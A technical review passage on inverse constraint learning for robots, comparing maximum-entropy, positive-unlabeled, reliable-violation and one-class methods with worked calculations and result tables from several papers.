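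The inference depends on knowing the reward. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. For example, an expert who enjoys the view from the upper bridge would choose that bridge even if there were no lion. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) calls it restrictive to assume that the reward is fully known. Its method groups the demonstrations and learns each group's preferences together with the constraints that all the experts share.

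### The maximum-entropy baseline

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) bases the inference on a probability model in which a trajectory with total reward $R$ has a probability proportional to $e^R$ if all its states are allowed, and zero otherwise. Suppose the lower bridge gives 2 more reward than the upper one. If both were allowed, the expert would take the upper bridge with probability $1/(1 + e^2)$, or about 12 percent, and the chance of ten such demonstrations would be less than one in a billion. Forbidding the lower bridge raises that chance to 1. The algorithm repeatedly adds the constraint that makes the demonstrations most likely, but it works only with a finite list of states.

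Anwar and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network $\zeta(s)$, the *constraint function*, which ranges from 0 for forbidden to 1 for allowed. Its input can include the action as well as the state. Their method, which later papers call maximum-entropy constraint learning (MECL), trains a policy to maximize the reward under the current constraint and then changes the network in the direction

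$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \text{expert}}\bigl[\nabla \log \zeta(\tau)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \text{agent}}\bigl[\nabla \log \zeta(\tau)\bigr],$$

where $\zeta(\tau)$ is the product of the values along a trajectory. The first term raises $\zeta$ on the demonstrations, and the second lowers it on the rollouts. On the lower bridge only the second term applies, so $\zeta$ falls there. An additional regularizer pushes all values toward 1, so that the network forbids no more than it has to.

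The two terms conflict wherever the agent and the expert visit the same states, as Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, point out. The size of the effect follows from a detail of the algorithm. Anwar and colleagues use the same policy for several network updates, and they correct for this by weighting each rollout state by $\zeta_{new}(s)/\zeta_{old}(s)$. For trajectories of equal length, and without the regularizer, the two terms then balance at

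$$\zeta_{new}(s) = \min\left(1,\; \zeta_{old}(s)\,\frac{p_E(s)}{p_A(s)}\right).$$

If the agent uses a safe street twice as often as the expert, the street's value can fall from 0.9 to 0.45 in one round, which makes the street look forbidden. The agent will then avoid it, and the street's value can recover in later rounds. This conflict makes training slow and unstable, and if training stops at the wrong time, the learned constraint may forbid states that the expert visited.

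Anwar and colleagues tested MECL on a small grid and two simulated robots. On the grid, an agent could collect more reward by stepping back and forth on one tile than by going around the track as intended. MECL needed only one demonstration to prevent this. On the robots, MECL and a variant of GAIL that had access to the reward both matched the expert. An ordinary classifier trained to distinguish demonstrations from rollouts, which is the starting point for Peng and Billard's first method, did much worse.

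### From "demonstrated" to "allowed"

Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning General Continuous Constraint from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, train the classifier $\zeta$ with GAIL's labels, 1 for demonstration states and 0 for rollout states. Its output estimates the probability that a state comes from a demonstration, but the agent needs the probability that the state is allowed.

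The conversion comes from Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. Only allowed states carry labels, so

$$\Pr(\text{labeled} \mid s) = \Pr(\text{allowed} \mid s)\,\Pr(\text{labeled} \mid \text{allowed}, s).$$

Under SCAR, the last factor is the same for every allowed state and equals the label frequency $f$. Dividing by it gives

$$\Pr(\text{allowed} \mid s) = \frac{\Pr(\text{labeled} \mid s)}{f}.$$

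A state is more likely allowed than forbidden when this probability exceeds 0.5, which happens when the classifier's output exceeds $0.5f$. The only correction needed is therefore to move the threshold from 0.5 to $0.5f$.

Elkan and Noto illustrate the rule with artificial data in which 20 percent of the positives have labels. An example that is certain to be positive then has an ideal output of only 0.2, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject everything. They estimated $f$ as 0.193 by averaging the classifier's output over 20 held-out labeled examples, so the threshold is close to 0.1.

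Unlike Xu and Denil's approach, which changes the training loss, this one changes only how the agent uses the classifier's output. It ranks states the same way an ordinary classifier does, and moving the threshold does not stop the network from memorizing the demonstrations. To limit overfitting, Peng and Billard add a term that raises $\zeta$ at states drawn uniformly from the whole state space, so states tend to count as allowed unless there is evidence against them.

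Safety constraints suit the method in one respect, because an inaccurate value for $f$ may do no harm. If every state is either allowed or forbidden, and SCAR holds, an ideal classifier outputs $f$ at every allowed state and 0 at every forbidden one. Any threshold between those values then classifies every state correctly. Elkan and Noto's method would also estimate $f$ exactly under these conditions, but Peng and Billard set $f$ by hand in their experiments.

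The agent then trains on the known reward minus a fixed penalty for each step in a state at or below the threshold. Many constrained methods adjust the penalty's size automatically, but Peng and Billard found this too unstable. The constraint changes between rounds, so swings in the policy would affect the constraint, which would then affect the policy. The paper defines the penalty indicator twice, and the second definition swaps the two values, so implementing it as written would penalize the allowed states.

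### Filtering the rollouts and remembering violations

Training the policy to convergence in every round would take too long, so Peng and Billard update it only briefly before collecting new rollouts. Occasionally this produces a very poor policy. Its rollouts differ from the demonstrations because it performs badly, and a classifier trained on them labels harmless places as unsafe. The extra restrictions make the next policy worse, and eventually the process can collapse.

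A filter guards against this by keeping only rollouts whose total reward is at least

$$\bar{R}_E - k\,\sigma_E,$$

where $\bar{R}_E$ and $\sigma_E$ are the mean and standard deviation of the demonstrations' total rewards. If the demonstrations average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, $k = 1$ admits rollouts that earn at least 90. The text of the paper gives $k = 1$, but its list of settings has 0.05 for two tasks and 0 for the third.

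With a positive $k$, some rollouts that pass the filter earn less than the average demonstration and may be entirely safe. An integer program that required an unsafe cell in every rollout would fail on the safe ones, but a PU method is designed for an unlabeled set that includes allowed states. The margin also lets rollouts keep passing the filter late in training, when an agent that obeys the constraint can no longer earn more than the expert.

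The second addition addresses *constraint forgetting*, which Peng and Billard believe earlier work largely overlooked. In their example, two forbidden rectangles lie between the start and the goal. In the first round, the agent drives through the left rectangle, and the classifier learns to forbid it. In the second, the agent avoids the left rectangle but drives through the right one. No rollout now contains states from the left rectangle, so nothing keeps its score low, and further training can make the classifier allow it again. Once the agent behaves like the expert, the new data contain almost no information about the constraint, and random errors can erase what the network learned earlier.

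To prevent this, the method stores representative forbidden states from earlier rounds and includes them in later training. However, a state stored by mistake continues to be used as an example of a violation.

All these steps rely on an agent that breaks the unknown rule during training. Peng and Billard need only a simulator that returns the next state and the reward, so the violations can be harmless, but not every system has a simulator. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, criticize earlier methods for requiring either risky exploration or recorded behavior that may be unsafe. They learn a model of the system's movement from the demonstrations alone and use it to generate trajectories near the demonstrations but with higher rewards, which stand in for the violations. They also look for places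 where the expert passed up an available reward, because a constraint is the likely reason. In simulation, the method recovered constraints more accurately than existing fixed-data methods, and with less data. A model learned only from safe demonstrations should be least reliable far from them, which is presumably why the generated trajectories stay close to them.

### Two point robots and an ant

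Peng and Billard tested their method on three simulated tasks. A reinforcement learning agent that knew the true constraint provided the demonstrations.

| Task | Goal | True constraint | Demonstrations | Steps in each | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | Follow a circle of radius 10 | Stay between walls at $x = -6$ and $x = 6$ | 20 | 150 | 0.2 |
| Point-Obstacle | Reach a target | Avoid an irregular obstacle and the region to its left | 6 | 175 | 0.2 |
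| Ant-Wall | Run as far as possible | Stay on one side of a wall at $x = -3$ | 45 | 500 | 0.3 |

Peng and Billard used two measures. *Intersection over union* (IoU) is the area where the learned and true forbidden regions overlap, divided by the area the two cover together. If the learned region contains the whole true region plus an equal area of allowed states, the IoU is 0.5. The *unsafe rate* is the share of time steps at which the trained policy breaks the true constraint. A low unsafe rate alone can be misleading, because it also depends on how well the policy training works. IoU, as they acknowledge, counts all forbidden states equally, although those near the boundary matter most.

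On both point-robot tasks, the method had a higher IoU, a lower unsafe rate and less variation between runs than MECL. On Ant-Wall, the two methods' final results were nearly equal, and the new method's policy never broke the constraint. Peng and Billard attribute the small difference to the simplicity of a flat wall. Removing the memory made little difference on Ant-Wall but made results worse elsewhere, most clearly on Point-Obstacle, where the IoU kept oscillating after about two million steps.

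Each result is an average of only five runs, and the paper reports the scores only as learning curves. The runs used the same demonstrations, so the results don't show how much performance would vary with different ones from the expert. On Point-Obstacle, parts of the learned boundary remained wrong. Peng and Billard attribute these errors to the small number of demonstrations and their limited coverage, and argue that no method could avoid such errors without prior knowledge of the constraint.

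The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold. The new method differed from MECL in its loss, threshold, filter and memory, as well as in some network sizes and learning rates, and the ablation removed only the memory.

### Rerunning the baseline

The clearest evidence about the threshold comes from an appendix in which Peng and Billard reran Anwar and colleagues' original code on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that must not go past a wall at $x = -3$. As in the original paper, MECL earned much more reward than the ordinary classifier. But the constraints learned by the two methods had about the same IoU, so a better constraint could not explain the difference in reward.

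Peng and Billard traced it to the policy training. The agent's penalty is $\lambda$ times a cost of $1 - \zeta(s)$, and $\lambda$ keeps growing while the average cost exceeds a budget, listed as 0.0 in the original settings. At a state that the agent and the expert visit equally often, MECL can bring $\zeta$ close to 1, so the cost almost disappears. The ordinary classifier gives the same state 0.5 because it can't distinguish the two sources. Even an agent that behaves exactly like the expert then has a cost of 0.5 at every step, and $\lambda$ grows until avoiding the penalty matters more than the task.

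To test this explanation, they kept the ordinary classifier but applied a cost only where its output was below 0.2. The penalty weight stopped growing, and the reward eventually reached MECL's level. This variant is close to Peng and Billard's method, so moving the threshold helped even though the learned constraint was no more accurate. Anwar and colleagues had warned that a budget of exactly zero leaves no acceptable policy, and they describe the budget in their text as very small.

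The rerun covers one robot and one flat wall. In another test, Anwar and colleagues transferred constraints learned on the ant to a point robot and to an ant with two disabled legs. Only agents trained with MECL's constraints earned expert-level rewards. Agents trained with constraints from the ordinary classifier or the GAIL variant never broke a rule but earned less than an agent that ignored the rules. Anwar and colleagues concluded that these constraints forbade too much. A runaway penalty weight could also produce the ordinary classifier's result, but Peng and Billard did not repeat the transfer test.

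### Is a threshold of 0.2 possible?

The thresholds in the experiments can be checked against the theory. The following calculation is not in Peng and Billard's paper. Their loss averages over the demonstrations and the rollouts separately, so each set counts for half of the data. If a share $\eta$ of the rollout states is allowed, the allowed states make up $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta}{2}$ of the total, and the labeled ones make up $\frac{1}{2}$. The label frequency is therefore

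$$f = \frac{1/2}{1/2 + \eta/2} = \frac{1}{1 + \eta}.$$

Bekker and Davis's conversion for two separately drawn samples gives the same result. Since $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1, $f$ lies between 0.5 and 1, so the threshold $0.5f$ lies between 0.25 and 0.5.

In Point-Circle, an agent that ignores the walls and follows the circle at a constant speed spends about 41 percent of each lap between them. With $\eta = 0.41$, $f$ is 0.71 and the threshold is 0.35. As the agent learns to stay inside, $\eta$ approaches 1 and the threshold falls toward 0.25. It can't reach the 0.2 that Peng and Billard used, because $\eta$ would have to be 1.5, and the fraction of rollout states that are allowed can't exceed 1. The stored violations can't explain the difference, because adding forbidden states does not lower $f$.

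The value of 0.2 is better understood as a tuned setting. The classifier's ideal output is $p_E/(p_E + p_A)$, so each threshold sets a maximum ratio of agent visits to expert visits, above which a state counts as forbidden.

| Threshold | Implied $f$ | Implied $\eta$ | Largest accepted ratio of agent's visits to expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 2.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
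| 0.2 | 0.4 | impossible (1.5) | 4 |

If SCAR held exactly, the agent would never visit an allowed state more often than the expert does, and even a threshold just below 0.5 would be low enough. A lower threshold is useful because SCAR fails in practice. Suppose a safe side street accounts for 10 percent of the expert's time and 35 percent of the agent's. Its ideal output is $0.10/0.45 = 0.22$, so a threshold of 0.25 forbids it and a threshold of 0.2 allows it. But the lower threshold may also allow forbidden states near the boundary, because a network whose output changes smoothly from one place to the next may score them above 0.2.

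No threshold can separate allowed states that the expert never visits from forbidden ones. The road to the lion's bridge is safe, but it leads only to the bridge, so an expert who avoids the bridge has no reason to use the road. An ideal classifier therefore outputs 0 for both. Forbidding the road doesn't hurt performance on the original task, but if the robot later has to deliver something to a house on that road, the learned constraint will stop it.

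*Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* also adjusts a threshold but replaces SCAR with a different assumption about which positives get labels. In their second paper, Peng and Billard call SCAR potentially unrealistic for constraint learning and instead assume that no state is both allowed and forbidden.

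## Learning a safety constraint by first finding reliable violations

Moving the threshold works well only if SCAR roughly holds. In the side-street example, the classifier gave a safe street a low score because the agent used it more often than the expert did. Peng and Billard's second method first looks for rollout states that are almost certainly forbidden, then trains an ordinary classifier to separate them from the demonstrations. It doesn't compare how often the agent and the expert visit a state.

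### Separability instead of SCAR

Peng and Billard study only deterministic constraints that don't change over time, so separability holds by definition if the classifier's input contains everything the rule depends on. If a robot must avoid a cup only when the cup is full, but the input is only the gripper's position, the same position is sometimes allowed and sometimes forbidden.

Separability does not show which rollout states are forbidden, so the method relies on a second assumption, that rollout states far from every demonstration are probably forbidden. Most of its errors come from this assumption.

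### One round of training

1. Update the policy under the current constraint, and run it from the starting point of each demonstration.
2. Keep the rollouts that earn more than the demonstration from the same start.
3. For each state in these rollouts, compute the average distance to the $k$ nearest demonstrated states. If it exceeds a threshold $d_r$, the state is a *reliable violation*.
4. From each rollout, add the state closest to the reliable violations.
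5. Train the constraint function $\zeta$ to separate the demonstrations from the reliable violations of this round and all earlier ones. Then go back to step 1.

Peng and Billard recommend a $k$ of 1 to 3, because successive states in a demonstration are nearly identical.

In an invented example, a gripper must not pass over a glass. The expert goes around it, while a rollout takes the straight line. Seven states along that line, spaced 10 cm apart, are 0, 6, 11, 15, 11, 6 and 0 cm from the nearest demonstrated state, and the middle three are over the glass.

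| Threshold $d_r$ | Selected in step 3 | Selected after step 4 | True violations among them | Safe states among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 cm | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 cm | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 cm | 5 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Step 4 is useful when the expert passes close to the true boundary, because step 3 can't find violations within $d_r$ of a demonstration. When step 3 has already found the whole forbidden region, step 4 adds a safe state. The table assumes that step 4 searches only the states not yet selected. The printed formula omits this condition, but without it a selected state would be its own closest match.

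With $N$ demonstration states in the set $\mathcal{D}$ and $M$ reliable violations in the set $\mathcal{V}$, the loss for step 5 is

$$L(\zeta) = -\frac{1}{N+M}\left[\sum_{s \in \mathcal{D}} \log \zeta(s) + \sum_{s \in \mathcal{V}} \log\bigl(1 - \zeta(s)\bigr)\right].$$

The paper prints a minus sign between the two sums. Minimizing that version would push $\zeta$ toward 1 at the violations, so the network would learn to allow them.

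Training does not use the rollout states that steps 3 and 4 leave out. A safe street that the agent uses too often is therefore no longer treated as a negative, as long as it lies close to a demonstration. Since the remaining negatives should be correct, the threshold on $\zeta$ can stay at 0.5. TAILO selects safe negatives on the same principle, but with a PU classifier instead of a distance.

The filter in step 2 also has a problem with negative rewards. It keeps a rollout with reward $r$ if $(1 - \delta)\,r$ is at least the demonstration's reward, where $\delta$ allows for demonstrations that are slightly worse than optimal. With positive rewards, $\delta = 0.03$ means a rollout must earn about 3 percent more than the demonstration. But in the reaching tasks the reward is the negative of the path length, and multiplying a negative number by 0.97 makes it larger. As printed, the filter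 would therefore admit paths up to about 3 percent longer than the demonstration, which may be safe.

### Two kinds of policy

Peng and Billard tested two ways to make a policy obey the learned constraint. The first is constrained reinforcement learning, which penalizes each forbidden step. Their earlier method kept the penalty's weight fixed for stability, but this one uses an algorithm that adjusts the weight more smoothly.

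The second, *dynamical system modulation*, needs no policy training for these tasks. It starts from a velocity command that points straight at the goal and rescales it near the learned boundary. With

$$\Gamma = 1 + 10\,(\zeta - 0.5)^{0.2},$$

it multiplies the part of the velocity directed at the obstacle by $1 - 1/\Gamma$ and the parts along the boundary by $1 + 1/\Gamma$. Where $\zeta = 1$, these factors are 0.90 and 1.10, so the command hardly changes. On the boundary, where $\zeta = 0.5$, they are 0 and 2, so the gripper slides around the obstacle. This policy provably never enters the learned forbidden region, but the proof does not cover violations that the classifier missed. It also works only for robots that accept velocities as commands, such as an arm with a controlled gripper.

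### Results on four tasks

| Task | Hidden constraint | Demonstrations | $d_r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching in 2D | Avoid an obstacle made of two ellipses | 4 | 0.12 |
| Reaching in 3D | Avoid tall cylinders | 10 | 0.03 |
| Velocity limits | Move more slowly in two of three directions | 30 | 0.01 |
| Half-cheetah, 18 dimensions | Stay in front of a wall at $x = -3$ | 30 | 2.6 |

In both reaching tasks, the unsafe rate fell to nearly zero, and the method beat the maximum-entropy baseline, MECL, on IoU and unsafe rate. In 2D, MECL forbade even some states the expert had visited. On the half-cheetah, the new method had the highest IoU and the second-lowest unsafe rate of four methods. A variant that replaced the distances with a probability model of the demonstrations did worse, possibly because there were too few demonstrations to fit such a model. As in the earlier experiments, repeated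 runs used the same demonstrations.

In the velocity task, the robot could move at up to 0.58 m/s in each direction, but the imagined user wanted at most 0.48 m/s along $x$ and 0.19 m/s along $z$. The method reached an IoU of 0.87 and an unsafe rate of 3.5 percent, compared with 0.77 and 28.1 percent for MECL.

The IoU values understate the difference between the methods. The allowed velocities make up only $\frac{0.48}{0.58} \times \frac{0.19}{0.58} = 27$ percent of the original range, so a model that forbade every velocity would have an IoU of 0.73. MECL's average is barely above that. Its unsafe rate shows that, in at least some runs, it instead allowed many velocities that the user did not want.

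### What a low unsafe rate can hide

For the 3D task, Peng and Billard also report recall (the share of the truly forbidden region that the model classifies as forbidden) and precision (the share of the region classified as forbidden that truly is). The results are averages over 15 runs.

| | Constrained reinforcement learning | Modulated dynamical system |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Recall | 94.2% | 99.9% |
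| Precision | 47.6% | 42.1% |
| Unsafe rate | 0.47% | 0.15% |
| Training time | 13.4 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

More than half of the region the model marks as unsafe is safe, and that region is roughly 2 to 2.4 times as large as the true unsafe region. An unsafe rate below half a percent therefore doesn't show that the model has learned the constraint. A model that marked everything except the demonstrated paths as unsafe could achieve the same rate, as could a robot that never moved. Peng and Billard do not report how often the robot reached its goal.

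How much the extra restriction matters depends on where it lies, which the averages don't show. Increasing a cylinder's radius by 41 percent doubles its volume, so the low precision could come from a safety margin of a few centimeters around each obstacle, which many users would welcome. It could also come from a corner of the workspace that no demonstration entered but that the robot may need for its next task.

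### A class prior under another name

Peng and Billard acknowledge that the results depend fairly strongly on $d_r$. The method forbids more states when $d_r$ is low, and at zero it treats nearly every undemonstrated state as a violation. For positions in space, $d_r$ is roughly the distance the expert keeps from the obstacle, which a user can estimate.

The half-cheetah's state mixes positions, angles and velocities, so the distance between two states has no natural unit. Peng and Billard rescaled each dimension to have the same variance and ran a policy without any constraint. They then assumed that about 80 percent of the resulting states were reliable violations, which gave a threshold of 2.6. This amounts to assuming a class prior $\eta$ of at most 0.2 for those rollouts. The method doesn't assume SCAR, but it still needs an estimate of how much of the unlabeled data is good.

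If only half of the states were violations, at least 30 of every 80 selected would be safe, and the memory would keep them as negatives in every later round. The user can't check the figure without knowing where the wall is.

The advantage of this version of the prior over a constant $\eta$ in the loss is that the assumed share of violations falls as the policy improves. The user makes the guess once, for the first policy, and the distance threshold then stays fixed, so fewer states exceed it as the policy stops crossing the wall. The adjustment is imperfect if the algorithm rescales the data in every round, because a threshold of 2.6 then corresponds to a different distance in the original units each time.

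A few examples of failure make it possible to calculate a distance threshold instead of guessing it. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) measures how close a state is to known unsafe states. It sets the threshold so that the warning region contains at least a chosen share of future unsafe states from the same distribution. With 30 examples, that share can be as high as 30/31, or about 97 percent. The guarantee covers only recall, so a warning region covering the whole workspace would also satisfy it. To keep safe states out, the method can also use safe data, by taking the difference between a state's distances to the nearest unsafe and nearest safe examples.

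### Distances, unvisited places and new goals

With a threshold of 2.6 in 18 rescaled dimensions, a state counts as a violation if it is 2.6 standard deviations from every demonstration in position alone, or if it differs by only 0.62 standard deviations in each dimension. The second state may be in front of the wall, with legs at slightly unusual angles and speeds. Only position matters to this constraint, but the distance gives all 18 dimensions equal weight, so it can pick up on irrelevant differences, much as a GAIL discriminator can pick up on lighting. Peng and Billard tried two other distance formulas, which also treat all dimensions alike, and got similar results after tuning the threshold. They suggest learning the distance from data in future work. For now, a user who knows what a constraint depends on can restrict the classifier's input, as Peng and Billard did in the velocity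 task by using only the action.

Distances can't identify safe places that the expert had no reason to visit, so the method would select the road to the lion's bridge as a reliable violation. The integer program by Chou and colleagues would leave the road undecided, because it is guaranteed to mark only true violations, though it may miss some. A robot that treats undecided places as safe will therefore sometimes enter unsafe ones, while a robot that uses distances will more often be too cautious.

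Excess caution does the most harm when a robot reuses a constraint for a new task. Peng and Billard trained a robot to avoid four cups in two arrangements and then moved the starting points and goals. The robot still avoided the cups without retraining. They show only examples of this and report no success rates.

### Learning from safe data alone

*One-class* methods learn the constraint without any rollouts. They model the region that the demonstrations cover and forbid everything outside it.

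*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) describes that region as a set of boxes. A decision tree finds the boxes by locating the ranges where the demonstrations are dense, which produces a list of readable rules. Unlike the methods above, this step doesn't require the reward function. The paper's safety argument relies on the region being convex, but a union of boxes generally isn't. In the paper's example, the two boxes form an L, which isn't convex.

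Many of the rules only record where the expert happened not to go. Baert and colleagues use the agent's behavior only in the last step, to remove these rules. They train an agent under all the rules and discard those it almost never breaks. They reason that an agent seeking reward will often break a real constraint and rarely an irrelevant one. In a small navigation example, this reduced six rules to one.

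The experiments also tested whether constraints carry over between tasks and robots. The table shows results for a simple point robot, which had to reach a goal or push a box while avoiding hazards. "Cost" measures true violations.

| Source of the demonstrations | New task for the point robot | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reaching | Reaching | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Car robot, reaching | Reaching | 12.2 | 41.0 |
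| Point robot, pushing | Reaching | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Point robot, pushing | Pushing | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| Point robot, reaching | Pushing | 0.6 | 54.5 |

The constraint from the pushing task gave by far the lowest cost in the reaching task, but the robot hardly ever reached a goal. The constraint from the reaching task was too loose for the pushing task, and the cost doubled. Deeper trees also gave more restrictive rules.

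On recorded traffic from German highways, agents trained with the learned rules collided or left the road less often than agents with a hand-designed reward. But one rule sets a minimum speed of 20.67, presumably in meters per second (about 74 km/h), so slowing down for a traffic jam would violate it.

Other one-class methods score each action by how well it fits the demonstrations. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes a version that treats these scores as probabilities of being safe and multiplies them along a trajectory. If every action has a 99 percent chance of being safe, a 200-step trajectory has a 13 percent chance of being safe, so small doubts about unfamiliar actions compound quickly.

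*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) compares methods that use only safe data with one that also uses rollouts. All of them train a *safety filter*, which changes a controller's command only when the command would lead to danger. ROCBF, which uses only safe data, labels the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe. The paper's own method, ICL-CBF, runs a known controller that ignores safety and learns which of its states the expert avoided. Each cell shows the collision rate followed by the success rate, in percent.

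| Task | ROCBF | ICL-CBF | Filter trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D robot, round obstacle | 0 / 9.8 | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 75.0 / 0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

In the first task, ROCBF never collided, but it succeeded in fewer than one run in ten. ICL-CBF was better in every task. But it has more information, because it is given the robot's dynamics and what the expert would have done without the constraint. ICL-CBF's learned constraint still forbade areas far from the obstacle, where there were no demonstrations.

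ICL-CBF is closer to moving the threshold than to searching for reliable violations. Its classifier $c$ is trained to output −1 for the expert's states and +1 for all of the controller's, and states where $c$ reaches a threshold are labeled unsafe in the filter's training data. With equal amounts of expert and controller data, the ideal output is $(p_A - p_E)/(p_A + p_E)$. A threshold of 0.6, which Yang and Sibai used for two tasks, therefore forbids states that the controller visits at least four times as often as the expert does. The threshold of 0.2 in Peng and Billard's first method implies the same ratio. Yang and Sibai used 0.4 and 0.3 for the other tasks and found performance highly sensitive to this choice.

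The same trade-off appears in one-class monitors for language models. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) warns that such a monitor can raise false alarms on harmless inputs that differ from its safe training data. An operator may then loosen the threshold and miss more unsafe inputs. The paper advises against using unsupervised monitors as standalone replacements for supervised ones.

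### How often better-than-expert rollouts break the rules

The filter in step 2 assumes that a rollout that earns more reward than the expert has broken a rule. Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this is true for rollouts generated from a model learned on safe demonstrations. On five simulated robots, 92 to 100 percent of the selected rollouts contained at least one violation, and 75 to 100 percent of their states were violations. For the half-cheetah with a wall at $x = -3$, 87 percent of states were violations. That makes Peng and Billard's guess of 80 percent plausible, although these rollouts were only 24 steps long and started from demonstrated states. The share of them violating the constraint was zero at the first step and 83 percent at the last.

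Correct negatives were still not enough to learn the constraint accurately. In one ablation, the classifier learned only that demonstrations are safe and that better-than-expert rollouts are, on average, unsafe. This training resembles Peng and Billard's step 5 without the distance threshold. In a mixed set of recordings, 26 to 77 percent of the states were truly allowed, but the classifier allowed only 1 to 15 percent. The full method, which also requires the constraint to explain why the expert's behavior was optimal, allowed 20 to 68 percent.

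Another ablation removed the demonstrations from the constraint's loss, and the resulting constraint forbade everything. Half-cheetah agents trained with it never broke the true constraint and earned a return of −3. Agents trained with the full method broke the true constraint in 54 of 1,000 steps and earned a return of 2,338.

In four mazes, the full method had an average IoU of 0.71, compared with 0.43 for the best earlier method, which also had access to possibly unsafe recordings. Because the methods use different score scales, Zhang and colleagues marked the highest-scoring 15 percent of each maze as forbidden, so the comparison shows which method ranks places best. Someone using the constraint on a real robot would have to guess that percentage, which is another form of the class prior.

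### When the labeled examples are violations

Other recent methods start from labeled bad behavior and treat the rest as unlabeled. *SafeMIL* (2025) uses a few rejected trajectories and a larger set of mixed quality. Pieces of a rejected trajectory may be harmless, so the method compares groups of pieces. A large enough group from rejected trajectories should have a higher average cost than a group from unlabeled ones. The policy then clones the unlabeled behavior that looks safe. *OSIL* (2026) learns a cost from the same two kinds of data and uses it to constrain a policy. *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (2025) trains a safety filter on a small labeled set and many unlabeled trajectories from poor controllers.

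*Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) presents the method closest to Xu and Denil's loss. Its positive examples are unsafe decisions, defined as those that led to a violation, such as a fall, within the next 10 steps. All other decisions are unlabeled, because a robot can come close to falling without doing so in that time. A classifier trained with the non-negative PU loss predicts the risk of each short action sequence. Before acting, the agent samples 512 sequences, keeps the 64 with the lowest risk, samples new ones around them, and repeats this six times.

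Zhang and Guo compared methods on four simulated robots by dividing the average reward per step by the number of violations during training. Their method had the highest ratio on three robots and came second on the four-legged Ant. Its lead was clear for the half-cheetah (174 against 147 for the next best method) but negligible for the humanoid (0.72 against 0.71), and each result is an average of only three runs. Removing the risk classifier made performance much worse in both environments where they tried it. They did not test a classifier with an ordinary PN loss, so the experiments show that predicting risk helps, but not how much the PU loss contributes.
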